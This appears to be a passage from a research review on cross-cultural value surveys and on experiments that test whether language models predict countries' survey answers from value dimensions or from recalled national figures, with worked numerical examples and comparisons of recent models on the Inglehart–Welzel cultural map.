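Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, analyzed three datasets with about 169,000 respondents in total. Students and teachers in 67 countries had rated abstract values, representative samples in 19 European countries had answered the portrait questionnaire, and representative samples in 62 countries had answered the World Values Survey. On average, country accounted for only 2% to 12% of the variation in individuals' values. People in most places gave high priority to values related to autonomy,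 close relationships and competence. Only conformity looked like a good candidate for a value that people share within a culture but not across cultures.

Fischer and Schwartz tested and rejected the explanation that people hide real differences between countries by judging themselves against their neighbours. For example, someone in a very obedient society might call herself only moderately obedient. They also tested and rejected differences in how people use rating scales as an explanation.

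Opinions on particular subjects can differ more between countries than basic values do. Palikot, Haas and Kryś (2025), in *Progressing Discourse From "How Much a Human's Life is Cultural?"*, calculated the intraclass correlation for 243 World Values Survey variables, using data from 87,882 respondents in 59 countries.

| Subject | Average share of variation between countries |
|---|---|
| Sexuality | 31% |
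| Religion | 26% |
| Corruption | 17% |
| Migration | 17% |
| Economy | 13% |
| Science and technology | 9% |

The figure for qualities that children should learn was also below 10%. The pattern hardly changed when Palikot and colleagues grouped people by town, region or cultural zone instead of country. Even for the subjects that divided countries most, variation was greater within countries than between them.

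For abortion, the standard deviation was 26.9 points across Sweden, Nigeria, China, Germany and the UK, and 46.4 points across individuals. The ratio of the squares is 724/2,153, so differences between countries account for 34% of the variation. Even with Sweden at 74% and Nigeria at 2%, about two thirds of the variation is between people in the same country, mainly because Britons, Germans and Swedes disagree so much among themselves.

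Given these shares, a country's position on the map can tell us little about any one of its inhabitants. If the two axes accounted for half of the variation between countries on every subject, a country's position would account for about 15% of the variation in individual answers about sexuality and less than 5% for science and technology. This calculation is rough because the axes were built partly from questions about sex and religion and probably fit those subjects better.

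Country averages are still useful. An average over 1,000 people is precise even when they disagree, with a sampling error of about 1.5 percentage points for a share near 50%. National averages also tend to be stable. Inglehart and Welzel (2010), in *Changing Mass Priorities*, found that the averages of certain attitudes linked to modernisation were as stable as standard social indicators. Inglehart and Baker found that values differed much less between religious groups within a society than between countries. A model can therefore predict Nigeria's average answers accurately but still predict an individual Nigerian's answers poorly.

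### Patterns that reverse between countries and individuals

Schwartz's hierarchy orientation combines authority and humility, a structure that holds among countries but not among individuals. An example with nine invented people shows how this can happen. Each rates the importance of authority and then of humility from 1 to 10.

| | First person | Second person | Third person | Country average |
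|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 1, 7 | 4, 4 | 7, 1 | 4, 4 |
| Country B | 2, 8 | 5, 5 | 8, 2 | 5, 5 |
| Country C | 3, 9 | 6, 6 | 9, 3 | 6, 6 |

Within each country, the correlation between authority and humility is −1, because people who rate one higher rate the other lower by the same amount. Across the three country averages, the correlation is +1. Country accounts for 10% of the variation in each item, which is within the range that Fischer and Schwartz found, so the correlation can reverse without unusually large differences between countries.

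Each pattern gives bad predictions at the other level. Across countries, the average ratings for authority and humility are equal, which would suggest that someone in Country B who rates authority at 8 also rates humility at 8, but that person rates it at 2. Within Country B, each person's two ratings add up to 10, which would suggest that a country averaging 6 for authority averages 4 for humility, but Country C averages 6 for both.

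A language model might make the first mistake when a researcher gives it one person's value profile. Text about cultural differences often compares nations, and a model that learned mainly from such comparisons could apply the pattern among country averages to the person. Its answers would look coherent and might correlate as country averages do, but they would be wrong about the individual. The proper comparison for a personal profile is the pattern among individuals within each country. Pooling respondents from all countries mixes this pattern with the one between countries. In the invented data the pooled correlation is −0.8, and it would move towards +1 if the countries were further apart.

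Sometimes an item's loadings for individuals and countries have the same sign and differ only in size. The importance of God, for example, has a loading of 0.70 for individuals and 0.91 for countries. Squaring a standardised loading gives the share of an item's variation that the dimension accounts for, here 49% for individuals and 83% for countries.

Measurement error further limits how much values can explain about individuals' answers. The 21-item portrait questionnaire has an average reliability of 0.57, so even if a value completely determined some other answer, people's scores on that value would account for only about 57% of the variation in the answer. With the 57-item version, the limit is about 77%. Random errors largely cancel out in a national average, so they barely limit predictions for countries.

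### Measurement invariance and the dispute over the map

Comparing countries on a dimension assumes that the items work the same way in each country. Psychologists call this measurement invariance and usually test it in stages. They first check that the same items belong to the same dimension in each country (configural invariance), then that the loadings are equal (metric invariance), and finally that people at the same position give the same average answers (scalar invariance). Metric invariance lets researchers compare how a value relates to other things in different countries, but they also need scalar invariance to compare the countries' average positions.

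Signing petitions, one of the map's indicators, illustrates the last condition. Suppose that in one country the share of people who have signed one is 40% plus 20 percentage points for each unit of self-expression. In another country, the share is 20% plus the same 20 points per unit, because signing is risky there. If both countries have a position of +0.5, then 50% of people have signed a petition in the first and 30% in the second. A researcher who applies the first country's formula to both will place the second at −0.5, mistaking a difference in risk for a difference in values.

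In *Value Orientations From the World Values Survey*, Alemán and Woods (2016) tested the two map axes and two newer indices by the political scientist Christian Welzel. They fitted the same factor model to many countries and checked whether the loadings and average answers could be treated as equal. They concluded that the scores were not comparable across the survey's full range of countries. If they are right, part of the distance between Sweden and Nigeria on the map may come from the survey items rather than from differences in values.

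Welzel and Inglehart (2016) replied in *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence* that this was the wrong test. Factor models of this kind treat an index as reflective, which means that a hidden quantity causes the answers, so the items should correlate. Welzel and Inglehart regard their indices as formative, which means that the items together define the quantity. A cost-of-living index, for example, includes both rent and food prices whether or not they rise together. For Welzel and Inglehart, the important test of an index is whether its country averages relate to outside measures, such as democracy, as the theory predicts.

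The drawback of this defence is that a formative index can't explain the answers that define it, just as a cost-of-living index can't explain the rent. The defence also fits awkwardly with the history of the map, because Inglehart and Baker found the axes by looking for items that rise and fall together, and items in a purely formative index don't have to. Still, it works well enough for ranking countries, because a weighted sum can be a useful summary even if nothing inside people corresponds to it.

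Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2021) went further in *Non-invariance? An Overstated Problem With Misconceived Causes*. They argued that unequal correlations often result from the arithmetic of scales with fixed ends, and so don't show that people in different cultures understand the items differently. The King's College London figures illustrate this. If everyone who accepts abortion also accepts divorce, the correlation between the two yes-or-no answers is as high as the percentages allow. That maximum is 0.87 in Sweden, where 74% accept abortion and 79% accept divorce, 0.62 in Nigeria, and 0.56 in Germany, where the figures are 29% and 57%. The correlations would differ even if the questions meant the same thing in all three countries.

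In *Why Measurement Invariance Is Important in Comparative Research*, Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2022) answered that factor models designed for ordered categories already deal with much of this problem. They also objected that Welzel and colleagues had not given enough theoretical reason to treat values as formative, and that correlations with outside measures can't rule out bias. The last point seems right. If signing a petition is riskier in autocracies, the petition item will be biased in a way that strengthens the index's correlation with democracy, and the bias will look like evidence of validity.

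The arithmetic argument shows that a failed invariance test has several possible causes, some of them harmless, but not that the cause was harmless in any particular country. This makes an error in a language model's placement of a country on the map ambiguous. The model's estimate of the country's values may be wrong, or the estimate may be right but fail to account for a local reason why people there answer one item differently. A table of national answers would already reflect that local reason, so where the items are least comparable, a model that recalls answers can outperform one that uses dimensions.

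### Schwartz values and moral foundations across cultures

Schwartz's theory has better evidence of this kind. Schwartz and Cieciuch tested the 57-item questionnaire in 49 cultural groups. It measured 15 of the 19 values reliably in the vast majority of groups and two more in most of them. Almost all the values passed the configural and metric tests. When Schwartz and Cieciuch mapped the correlations, the 19 values appeared around the circle in exactly the order the theory predicts.

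The order is a demanding prediction because nineteen values can be arranged around a circle in about 3.2 quadrillion ways, counting rotations and mirror images as the same arrangement. Some of the order is easy to guess, such as placing the two kinds of self-direction together, but most of it could have been wrong.

Other evidence fits the theory less well. Several researchers have found that the 21-item version does not separate the ten values well, though this is a weaker objection to the two broad contrasts, which don't depend on exact boundaries between the values. *Testing the Circular Structure of Human Values* (Steinmetz, Isidor and Baeuerle, 2012) combined 318 studies and grouped the countries into eight clusters by how their values were related. Departures from the expected circle are especially common in less developed countries. The circle is therefore a good first guess for an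 unfamiliar population, but if a language model's answers form a perfect circle for every country, they may fit the theory more closely than people's answers do.

Schwartz and Cieciuch's result also supports some comparisons more than others. With equal loadings, researchers can test whether tradition relates to religiosity in both Poland and Peru, but they need further evidence to claim that Poles value tradition more than Peruvians.

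Moral foundations are less stable. Atari and colleagues found that their relations to other traits vary across populations. The relation between purity and another trait in the United States, for example, may differ in strength or sign elsewhere. A model given an accurate moral foundations profile therefore still needs information about the person's population. This complicates any test that treats an effect of the country's name that remains after the profile is given as a sign of memorised answers, because the name can also indicate how to use the profile.

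Schwartz's values are more closely associated with political ideology in western European countries than in post-communist ones, and among more educated people than less educated ones. People who vote for populist parties tend to value universalism less and security more, but these values share only about 1% of their variation with the vote.

### Summary, prediction and cause

Saying that value dimensions "explain" cultural differences can mean that they summarise known answers, predict unknown ones, or cause people to answer as they do. The evidence is strongest for the first meaning. Two dimensions capture about 70% of the variation between countries in the indicators used to construct them, and around half in wider collections of cultural variables. Similar dimensions also keep appearing in new data.

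Most of these percentages measure how well the dimensions fit the answers they were derived from, and predicting answers to new questions is harder. The same factors reappear in independent data, which suggests that many new questions will also be related to them, at least across countries. But an average of one half can include some questions that fit closely and others that hardly fit at all, as the gap between Germany and Britain on unselfishness suggests. A country's position alone is a weak predictor of an individual's answers, and a personal value profile helps only to the extent that it is reliable and related to the question.

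Forecasts of where unsurveyed countries will appear on the map, such as those in *Exploring the Unknown*, can show that a theory of how societies develop predicts countries' positions correctly, but they do not test whether those positions predict the answers to a new question.

The evidence on causes is much less conclusive. Inglehart and Baker found that economic development is associated with more rational, tolerant and trusting values, but that a Protestant, Orthodox, Confucian or communist past also has a lasting effect. Beugelsdijk and Welzel (2018), in *Dimensions and Dynamics of National Culture*, found that roughly half of the variation in national orientations was unique to each country. Both results concern where values come from. Correlations between countries can't show whether those values then produce people's survey answers.

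Rising wealth, for example, could change answers about obedience and divorce for separate reasons. Pensions may make parents less dependent on obedient children, and paid work may make divorce more acceptable by making it easier for women to leave a marriage. Richer countries would then value obedience less and accept divorce more, and factor analysis would place the two answers on one dimension even if no shared value connected them. A language model could similarly estimate both answers from a country's wealth, and its answers would line up along the same dimension without the model representing any value.

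## How to tell use of value dimensions from recall of national answers

Researchers can't tell from survey data what produces people's answers, but they have more control over a language model. They can describe a country without naming it, describe a country that doesn't exist, or attach the wrong name to a description, and see how the model's answers change. These experiments can distinguish use of value dimensions from recall of national answers only where the two explanations predict different answers, so we need to state both more exactly.

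### The two explanations as formulas

If two latent dimensions account for national differences, the average answer in country c to item j is

m_cj = a_j + λ_j1 · f_c1 + λ_j2 · f_c2 + u_cj

Here f_c1 and f_c2 are the country's positions on the two dimensions, λ_j1 and λ_j2 are the item's loadings on them, and a_j is the average answer in a country that scores zero on both dimensions. The last term, u_cj, is the part of the country's answer that the dimensions don't explain. It probably accounts for much of the gap between Britain and Germany on unselfishness.

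A language model that relies only on the dimensions can compute the first three terms but not u_cj. A model that relies only on recall gives T_cj, the entry for that country and item in a stored national answer table. A correct entry is the survey result, so it includes u_cj. On old data, researchers can fit the dimensions to the human answers, compute u_cj for each country and item, and check whether the model's estimates depart from the formula in the same directions as u_cj. If they do, the model has information about particular countries that isn't in the dimensions.

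If f_c1 were national wealth instead of a value, most of the tests below would come out the same way.

| Test | Use of dimensions | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out item from a published survey | Approximate answer | Exact answer |
| Item that no survey has asked | Approximate answer | No answer, or the answer to a similar item |
| Value profile of an unnamed country | Same answer as with the name | No answer, unless the profile identifies the country |
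| Invented value profile | Answer changes steadily with the profile | No answer, or that of a similar real country |
| Value profile with the wrong country's name | Answer follows the profile | Answer follows the name |

In the first row, a held-out item is missing from the profile in the prompt, but the model may still have seen its results in training. Both explanations therefore predict success on held-out items from an old survey.

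### A worked example

Suppose an invented item asks people to rate something from 1 to 10, and one dimension matters. The intercept is 5 and the loading is 1.5. Three countries, X, Y and Z, have these positions and answers:

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position on the dimension | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Estimate from the dimension | 3.5 | 5.0 | 6.5 |
| True average, and estimate from recall | 3.2 | 5.4 | 6.4 |

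Predictions from the dimension are off by 0.3, 0.4 and 0.1, and the squares of these errors add up to 0.26. The squared distances of the true averages from their mean of 5.0 add up to 5.36. The dimension therefore explains 1 − 0.26/5.36, or about 95%, of the variation between countries, while recall explains 100%. With real survey error added, nobody could tell the two apart from these scores.

Now a researcher gives the model X's value profile but says that the people live in Z. A model that uses the value dimension would estimate 5 + 1.5 × (−1) = 3.5, while one that recalls Z's national answer would estimate 6.4. These estimates differ by 2.9 points, compared with at most 0.4 when the name and profile matched.

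A real model may give an answer between 3.5 and 6.4. An answer of 4.1, for example, is about a fifth of the way from 3.5 to 6.4, which suggests that the profile mattered more than the name. The name can also have a legitimate effect. Z's true average is 0.1 below what its position implies, so a model that used the dimension and accounted for this deviation would answer 3.4, which is easy to distinguish from 6.4. On an item like unselfishness, though, such deviations may be as large as the effect of swapping the names, so the test works best on items that the dimensions explain well.

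### Experiments with wrong country names

Powdthavee and Geiger (2026), in *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action*, ran a version of this test for 125 countries. Four models estimated what share of their compatriots people in each country *believe* would give 1% of their income to fight climate change. The prompt supplied statistics about the country, including the share who said they would give. Swapping the names of rich and poor countries while leaving the statistics in place changed the average error by less than one percentage point. Swapping high and low willingness figures raised the average error by 5.3 points for GPT-4o mini, 3.8 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 1.6 for Llama 4 Maverick and 0.8 (not statistically significant) for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

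Powdthavee and Geiger conclude that the models mostly reason from the information in the prompt, but concede that they can't fully rule out retrieval. The result is fairly convincing for GPT-4o mini and Gemini, but these were the two least accurate models. For Claude, the most accurate, neither change made much difference. Average error can also hide the effect of a swap, which can move some estimates towards the truth and others away from it. It would be better to look at the estimates themselves, as with 3.5 and 6.4 above. The models were also told not to rely on memorised survey results, which could have suppressed recall that would occur with an ordinary prompt.

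The models did worse in poorer and less connected countries, but it seems wrong to rely on this as evidence against recall. Recall of text from the internet would produce the same pattern, since there is less text about those countries. The argument against recall assumes that it would produce similar errors in all countries.

In *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, Wang (2026) gave two small open models demographic descriptions of European Social Survey respondents from 30 countries and had the models answer 42 items as those people. Wang then gave every description the name of a wrong country. For one of the models, Qwen 2.5-7B, on items whose numbering ran in the same direction as the question, the median correlation between the model's averages and the respondents' real country averages was 0.56 with the right name, 0.40 with no name and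 0.34 with a wrong one. The name therefore affected the answers, but when it was wrong, they matched the named country hardly any better than the real one.

Neither explanation predicts this, because a model that only recalled national answers should have given the named country's answers, and one that only used the profile should have ignored the country's name. But the profiles covered things like age, education and household, and the closest they came to a value was left–right position, so the experiment doesn't show whether a value profile would have overridden the name.

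### Prediction and accommodation

A table that fits countries X, Y and Z perfectly gives no reason to trust it on a fourth, because someone filled it in from those three countries' answers. Philosophers of science call this accommodation, meaning that a theory agrees with an observation used to build it. In prediction, the theory agrees with an observation that was not used to build it. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation*, notes that early writers commonly drew the distinction by time. For a language model, the date of a survey matters less than whether its results influenced the training.

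Hitchcock and Sober (2004) argue in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* that a successful prediction can count for more than an equally good fit to known data, because a theory with many adjustable numbers can fit the accidents in the data along with the real pattern. They suggest that accommodation, which means fitting a theory to known data, is a defective method only when it includes no safeguard against this. A successful prediction is then evidence about how the theory was built, which is close to what we want to know about a language model.

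Fitelson and Sharber illustrate overfitting with curves in *Some Remarks on the Model Selection Problem*. A polynomial of degree at most n − 1 can pass through any n data points at different positions. For countries X, Y and Z, that polynomial is the parabola 5.4 + 1.6f − 0.6f², where f is a country's position. It fits them better than the line 5 + 1.5f, which misses all three points. But for a new country at position −2, the line predicts 2.0, while the parabola predicts −0.2, which is below the scale's minimum of 1.

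Researchers can sometimes allow for overfitting without new data. *How to Tell When Simpler, More Unified, or Less Ad Hoc Theories* uses a result by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike to estimate predictive accuracy from fit and simplicity. In the usual form of Akaike's criterion, which *Model Selection* also discusses, a theory's score is the logarithm of the data's probability under the theory, minus the number of adjustable parameters. For 66 countries and 200 questions, a full table would lose 13,200 points and the two-dimensional summary 732, so the table would have to fit the data much better to score higher.

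This works for comparing two explicit theories, but nobody can count how many of a language model's billions of parameters store survey answers. Size isn't a reliable sign of bad generalisation either. *What is overfitting* (2021) discusses "benign" overfitting, in which a system fits noisy training data exactly and still predicts new data well. So researchers need to test the model on survey answers that can't have been in its training data.

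Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, registered GPT-4.1's predictions before a survey began, so the model could not have recalled the results. They gave the model profiles of 1,271 people in and around Baltimore, including their answers to 258 questions from 2025, and had it answer 22 questions that were new in 2026. The predicted and actual average answers had a rank correlation of 0.71, compared with about 0.2 for two statistical baselines built from the 2025 answers.

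However, ranking questions by their average answer may only require knowing how people generally respond to such questions. Predicting which group answers higher on the same question is closer to the problem of national differences. The rank correlation between predicted and actual differences was 0.88 for city and county residents. It was 0.08 for conservatives and liberals, although these groups differed so little that two random halves of the human sample agreed at only 0.35. This is good evidence that a model can infer some group differences on unseen questions, but it comes from a single American metropolitan area, and the 258 answers in each profile could have helped in many ways that don't involve value dimensions.

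Choosing recent data is a weaker safeguard than registering predictions. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026), a study of forecasts about cancer trials, sorted trials by the date their results were posted. The newest group looked unseen, but every test trial had reached its main completion date before the training cutoff of one model, Claude, and only four of the newest group's 137 trials first showed a final status after that cutoff. Survey results could leak in the same way if a national team publishes its figures before the international dataset appears.

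### Controls

Testing a model on new questions rules out recall of their answers, but a high score can still have other causes. The simplest is that items differ in their average answers. Suppose people everywhere rate family near 9 and bribery near 2. If researchers pool the two items, a model that gives 9 and 2 for every country will have a nearly perfect correlation with the survey, even though it predicts no differences between countries. Researchers should therefore compute the correlation across countries separately for each item. In Wang's main experiment, the pooled correlation for Qwen was 0.82, but the median correlation for single items was 0.44.

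Scoring each item separately also showed that Qwen put the countries in roughly the reverse order on 11 of the 42 items, which was not visible in the pooled figure. On whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish, the correlation was −0.82. Ten of the 11 items used higher numbers for less agreement or less of something, and the prompt gave the range of numbers but not their meaning. When Wang labelled the ends of the scale in words, the reversal largely disappeared. Without that check, one might have concluded that the model had learned a dimension backwards.

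Swapping profiles between countries tests whether a country's own profile matters. Any long description may change a model's answers, perhaps by making them more definite, so an improvement over a prompt with no profile is weak evidence that the profile's content matters. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) describes a method that uses World Values Survey profiles to adjust a model's responses to moral dilemmas in 20 countries. With Qwen2.5-7B, the error was 0.3561 using each country's own profile, 0.3571 using a random other country's and 0.3589 using the most different one. Across the tests, a country's own profile did better than the wrong one in only 10 to 12 of the 20 countries.

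Daryani and colleagues used a similar control for change over time. Most countries in their data moved towards secular and self-expression values, so a model could score well by moving every country that way. They shuffled each model's movements between survey periods and checked whether the match with the real changes worsened. It did for Gemini 3.6 Flash and, narrowly, for Claude Opus 4.8. For GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.6-Plus, the difference was not statistically significant in the main analysis.

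To measure how much information the profile contains, researchers can fit a regression on the same profile items for all countries but one, then predict the answers of the country left out. If the regression explains 60% of the variation and the language model 30%, the language model is using the profile poorly. If the language model explains 90%, it probably has another source, and recall is an obvious candidate. The comparison is a little unfair to the language model on a new question, because the regression needs other countries' answers to that question.

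Simple statistical methods often match or beat language models in such comparisons. In Powdthavee and Geiger's study, Claude's average error was 4.6 percentage points, about the same as for two regressions using the same information. In Wang's study, estimating a country's value by averaging the other countries in its region gave a typical error of 0.056 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.180 for Qwen. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) found that none of four models beat a simple demographic predictor at guessing individuals' answers to an American survey, and all four did worse than the baselines on World Values Survey items.

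A text-similarity baseline estimates how well a model could do by answering each new item from an old one with similar wording. A model that uses value dimensions should do better than this baseline, especially on items that share a dimension but few words, such as questions about abortion and obedience.

The last control tests whether a value profile screens off the country's name, meaning that adding the name to the profile does not improve the prediction. Researchers can run the same prompts with and without the name. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues, 2026) found that adding nationality to value descriptions helped only modestly, though its prompt templates also name the country.

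Either result can mislead. The country's name may help only because it gives the model information about local conditions, such as the risk of signing a petition. If the name adds nothing, the model may have already inferred the country from the profile.

### When the profile gives the country away

Suppose 74% of people in a country accept abortion, 7% pick obedience as a quality children should learn and 63% trust most people. Anyone who knows the surveys would recognise Sweden or one of its neighbours. A language model might recognise it too and recall Sweden's other answers. It would then pass the test with an unnamed country and seem to show perfect screening off.

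The wrong-name test wouldn't reliably detect this either. In the worked example, a model that ignored the name Z, recognised X from the profile and recalled X's true average would answer 3.2, while a model using the dimension would answer 3.5. Both answers seem to follow the profile, and other errors could easily hide a gap of 0.3.

Even weak clues can identify a country. Wang trained a simple classifier on the demographic descriptions after removing the country's name, and it picked the right country out of 30 for 28.7% of the descriptions, compared with 3.3% for guessing. The most useful clues were phrases about education, marital status and main activity. These descriptions were of individuals, and a profile made of national averages should be much easier to recognise.

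Comparing people in the same country is one way to distinguish use of values from recall. If two people from Z have very different value profiles, a table of national averages gives 6.4 for both, while a model that uses values should give different answers. Researchers can check those answers against the two people's real ones if they use loadings for individuals rather than for countries. In Wang's experiment, adding the country's name to age and gender raised the median correlation across countries from −0.03 to 0.52, but the median correlation within countries stayed near zero. Labelling the ends of the scale in words raised the within-country figure to 0.08 on a set of 22 items, still well below the 0.21 that five demographic variables reached in an ordinary regression. The answers from these small models evidently depended on the country's name and hardly at all on the other details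 about the person.

A model could still get around this by matching each person to the country he or she most resembles. Invented profiles make that harder, because no table has an entry for them. With the numbers from the worked example:

| Invented position | +0.2 | +0.4 | +0.6 | +0.8 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate from the dimension | 5.3 | 5.6 | 5.9 | 6.2 | 8.0 |
| Recall of the most similar country | 5.4 | 5.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 |

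Answers should rise steadily if the model uses the dimension, but jump where the invented country becomes more similar to Z than to Y if the model recalls the most similar country's answer. If the model recalled and averaged the answers of several similar countries, they would also rise gradually between Y and Z, and the two explanations would be hard to tell apart there. But no weighted average of the three countries' answers can exceed 6.4, so positions beyond the real range are the most informative. Because nobody lives in an invented country, the experiment can show that answers follow the profile but not that they are correct.

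### What models have memorised about surveys

All of this matters more because language models have learned a good deal about the survey questionnaires. Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, tested 21 models on four questionnaires, including a 40-item version of Schwartz's portraits and the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. The models almost always identified which trait or value an item measured, with an average accuracy score of 0.94 out of 1. Many could also choose answers that would produce a requested score.

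Some of this may be ordinary reading comprehension, since a model can tell that a portrait about being rich concerns power without having memorised it. The evidence for memorised wording is more mixed. When asked to reproduce items from the item numbers alone, the models averaged 0.31 for similarity to the real text, about what a short definition of the trait would score. GPT-5 reached 0.56, and it filled in a missing keyword correctly 79% of the time, against an average of 39%. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) tested 37 models for word-for-word recall of a questionnaire in Lithuanian and found a high-recall rate of zero for 22 of them, but it could not rule out that the models had seen the English version or a paraphrase.

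A model that has learned which portraits measure conformity can answer all of them consistently without using conformity to answer other questions. Researchers should therefore take the profile items and the items to predict from different questionnaires where possible.

A model can know a questionnaire without knowing how each country answered it. No study appears to have tested directly whether models have memorised the World Values Survey's national averages. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) notes that studies of simulated respondents rarely check explicitly for overlap with training data.

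The best indirect evidence comes from changes over time. Daryani and colleagues asked four models about named countries in the years of past surveys. In the ten countries that had moved steadily in one direction, the models reproduced a median of only 45% to 68% of the movement. A model that recalled the national answers for every survey year would have reproduced all of it, so these models probably haven't memorized the full set, or don't use it when asked in this way. They could still remember a single figure for each country and item, perhaps a blend of several years, which would be enough to do well on most existing tests.

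## Where models place countries on the cultural map

The cultural map was an early way to check whether language models reproduce differences between countries. Tao and colleagues put its ten questions to five OpenAI models released between 2020 and 2024, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o. To find each model's default position, they first asked it to answer as "an average human being", without naming a country. The default positions were close to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-4o's was 0.20 map units from Finland, the closest country, and 4.10 from Jordan, the farthest.

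Tao and colleagues then told the models to answer as someone born and living in a particular country. This cut GPT-4o's average error, measured as the distance from each country's surveyed position, from 2.42 to 1.57. GPT-4's average error fell from 2.69 to 1.65, but GPT-3's fell only from 2.39 to 2.11. Naming the country reduced the error for 71% to 81% of countries, depending on the model. GPT-4o's error for Jordan fell from 4.10 to 0.36, but its error rose from 0.20 to 2.43 for Finland and from 2.40 to 3.94 for Taiwan.

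The misplacement of Finland is not strong evidence against recall, because a model could remember a country's survey results perfectly and still put the country in the wrong place. Tao and colleagues asked for a single answer to each question, which can't express a divided population. In the King's College London figures, for example, 63% of Swedes say most people can be trusted, so an average Swede would presumably say so too. The map calculation would then treat Sweden as if 100% had agreed. That would move Sweden from 0.9 to 2.9 standard deviations above the mean of the five countries in those figures.

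### Forty countries and four newer models

Daryani and colleagues avoided this problem by asking models to state a distribution of answers, such as 63% and 37%. They tested four recent models on 40 countries, each surveyed at least three times between about 1999 and 2023, for a total of 134 combinations of country and survey wave. One version of the prompt named neither a country nor a year, another named only the country, and a third named the country and the survey year. They averaged ten responses to each prompt.

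| | Gemini 3.6 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Qwen3.6-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from latest survey, no country named | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Same, country named | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Average lag behind latest survey, in years | 4.5 | 7.0 | 6.0 | 4.7 |
| Median share of real movement reproduced, ten steadily changing countries | 56% | 45% | 58% | 68% |
| Reversals reproduced, out of six | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

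Placing every country at the centre of this map would be off by about 0.40. The models' error was larger than that when the prompt named no country and much smaller when it named one, so they evidently have considerable information about particular countries. But the centre is an easy baseline to beat, and assigning each country its region's average position would probably beat it too.

Errors varied more between countries than between models. Averaged over the four models, the error was 0.09 for Iran and 0.40 for Thailand. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan were also among the five countries placed least accurately. The models may rely on a general pattern that East Asian countries don't fit, much as China's answers on abortion, obedience and trust didn't fit a single scale. A model using a correct table of each country's answers would not have this weakness. The coordinates can't confirm this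 explanation, because they don't show which answers were wrong. A shortage of text is not an obvious alternative, since most of these countries' languages are well represented online.

Some errors were in the same direction across countries. GPT-5.5, Claude and Qwen placed countries too far towards self-expression, by 0.04 to 0.12 on average. On the traditional-secular axis, Qwen placed them too far towards secular values, and the other three models placed them slightly too far towards traditional ones. Claude also put countries too close together on this axis, with 65% of the spread in the survey. In most cases, the models kept countries about as far apart as they are in the survey.

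*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) reached a less favourable result with a different kind of question. For its human data, 25,422 people in 90 societies rated how appropriate 15 everyday behaviours, such as flirting, would be in each of ten situations. The survey took place in 2023 and 2024, and much less has been written about its results than about the World Values Survey. If models' accuracy on the map came from recall, they would be expected to do worse on this survey. However, the samples were on average 70% students, and the average rating for a scenario in one society was typically based on only 54 ratings. Small samples add random differences between societies, which could make a model's estimates look too uniform.

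### Change over time

When the prompt named a country but no year, the models' positions were on average closest to the country's latest survey, but for many individual countries an earlier survey matched better. The lag in the table is the average gap between the best-matching survey and the latest one.

This lag is weaker evidence of outdated information than it seems. There is no survey after the latest one to match, so errors in any direction can produce a lag. Choosing one of each country's surveys at random would pick the latest for about 30% of the 36 countries in this analysis. The latest survey was the best match for 36% of countries with Claude and 42% with GPT-5.5, which is not far above chance. With Gemini and Qwen, it was the best match for about 57%.

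The prompts that named past years are more informative. The models moved 83% to 92% of countries in roughly the right direction, but this was easy because the countries shared a drift towards secular and self-expression values. The models moved the ten steadily changing countries too little. In four countries that had hardly changed, all the models produced more movement than the surveys showed, with medians of 0.11 to 0.17 compared with 0.10 in the surveys.

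Six countries had reversed direction on the map: India, Indonesia, Japan, Jordan, South Korea and Zimbabwe. Daryani and colleagues counted a reversal as reproduced if the model's path turned by at least 120 degrees at the right survey and covered at least half of the real distance around the turn. Only four of the 24 combinations of country and model met both criteria. Claude's path for Zimbabwe, for example, turned by 150 degrees at the right survey but covered only 19% of the real distance.

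The missing reversals and the incomplete movement are both evidence against the models recalling separate figures for every survey year. A general rule that societies become more secular and self-expressive would explain most of these results, including the extra movement in stable countries. But it wouldn't explain the timing of Gemini's movements, which matched the real changes better than chance in every version of the analysis.

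A model could also store a single figure for each country and item and add a general trend when the prompt names a year. The results also don't show that the models use dimensions, because the trend might change the answers about religion, abortion and petitions separately rather than change a country's position on two internal scales.

### How stable the default positions are

Nguyen and Ahmad tested whether a model's default position means much in the first place. They gave the ten items to twelve models, without naming a country, and varied the prompt in two ways. They repeated one prompt ten times, and they tried 30 wordings in neutral, friendly and combative tones. For each model and item, they calculated

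noise-to-signal ratio = (s_repeat + s_wording) / s_models

Here s_repeat and s_wording are the standard deviations of the model's answers across repetitions and across wordings. The "signal", s_models, is the standard deviation of the twelve models' average answers to the item. The ratio was above 1 in 49 of the 117 model–item pairs that had enough answers. In the most extreme case, changing only the tone moved Mistral-7B by 2.41 map units, which is comparable to the distance between some countries. Qwen2.5-3B never moved by more than 0.11 units.

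The choice of signal strongly affects the ratio. If the models' average answers on a ten-point item have a standard deviation of 0.2, and one model's answers vary by 0.3 in total, the ratio is 1.5. It is high because the models agree with each other, even though the model hardly changes its answer. A low ratio doesn't show accuracy either. GPT-4o-mini had a median ratio of 0.00, yet its coordinate on the self-expression axis was 6.05, compared with 3.66 for GPT-4o. Nguyen and Ahmad describe the ratio as a check on reliability, which is necessary for a valid measurement but doesn't guarantee one.

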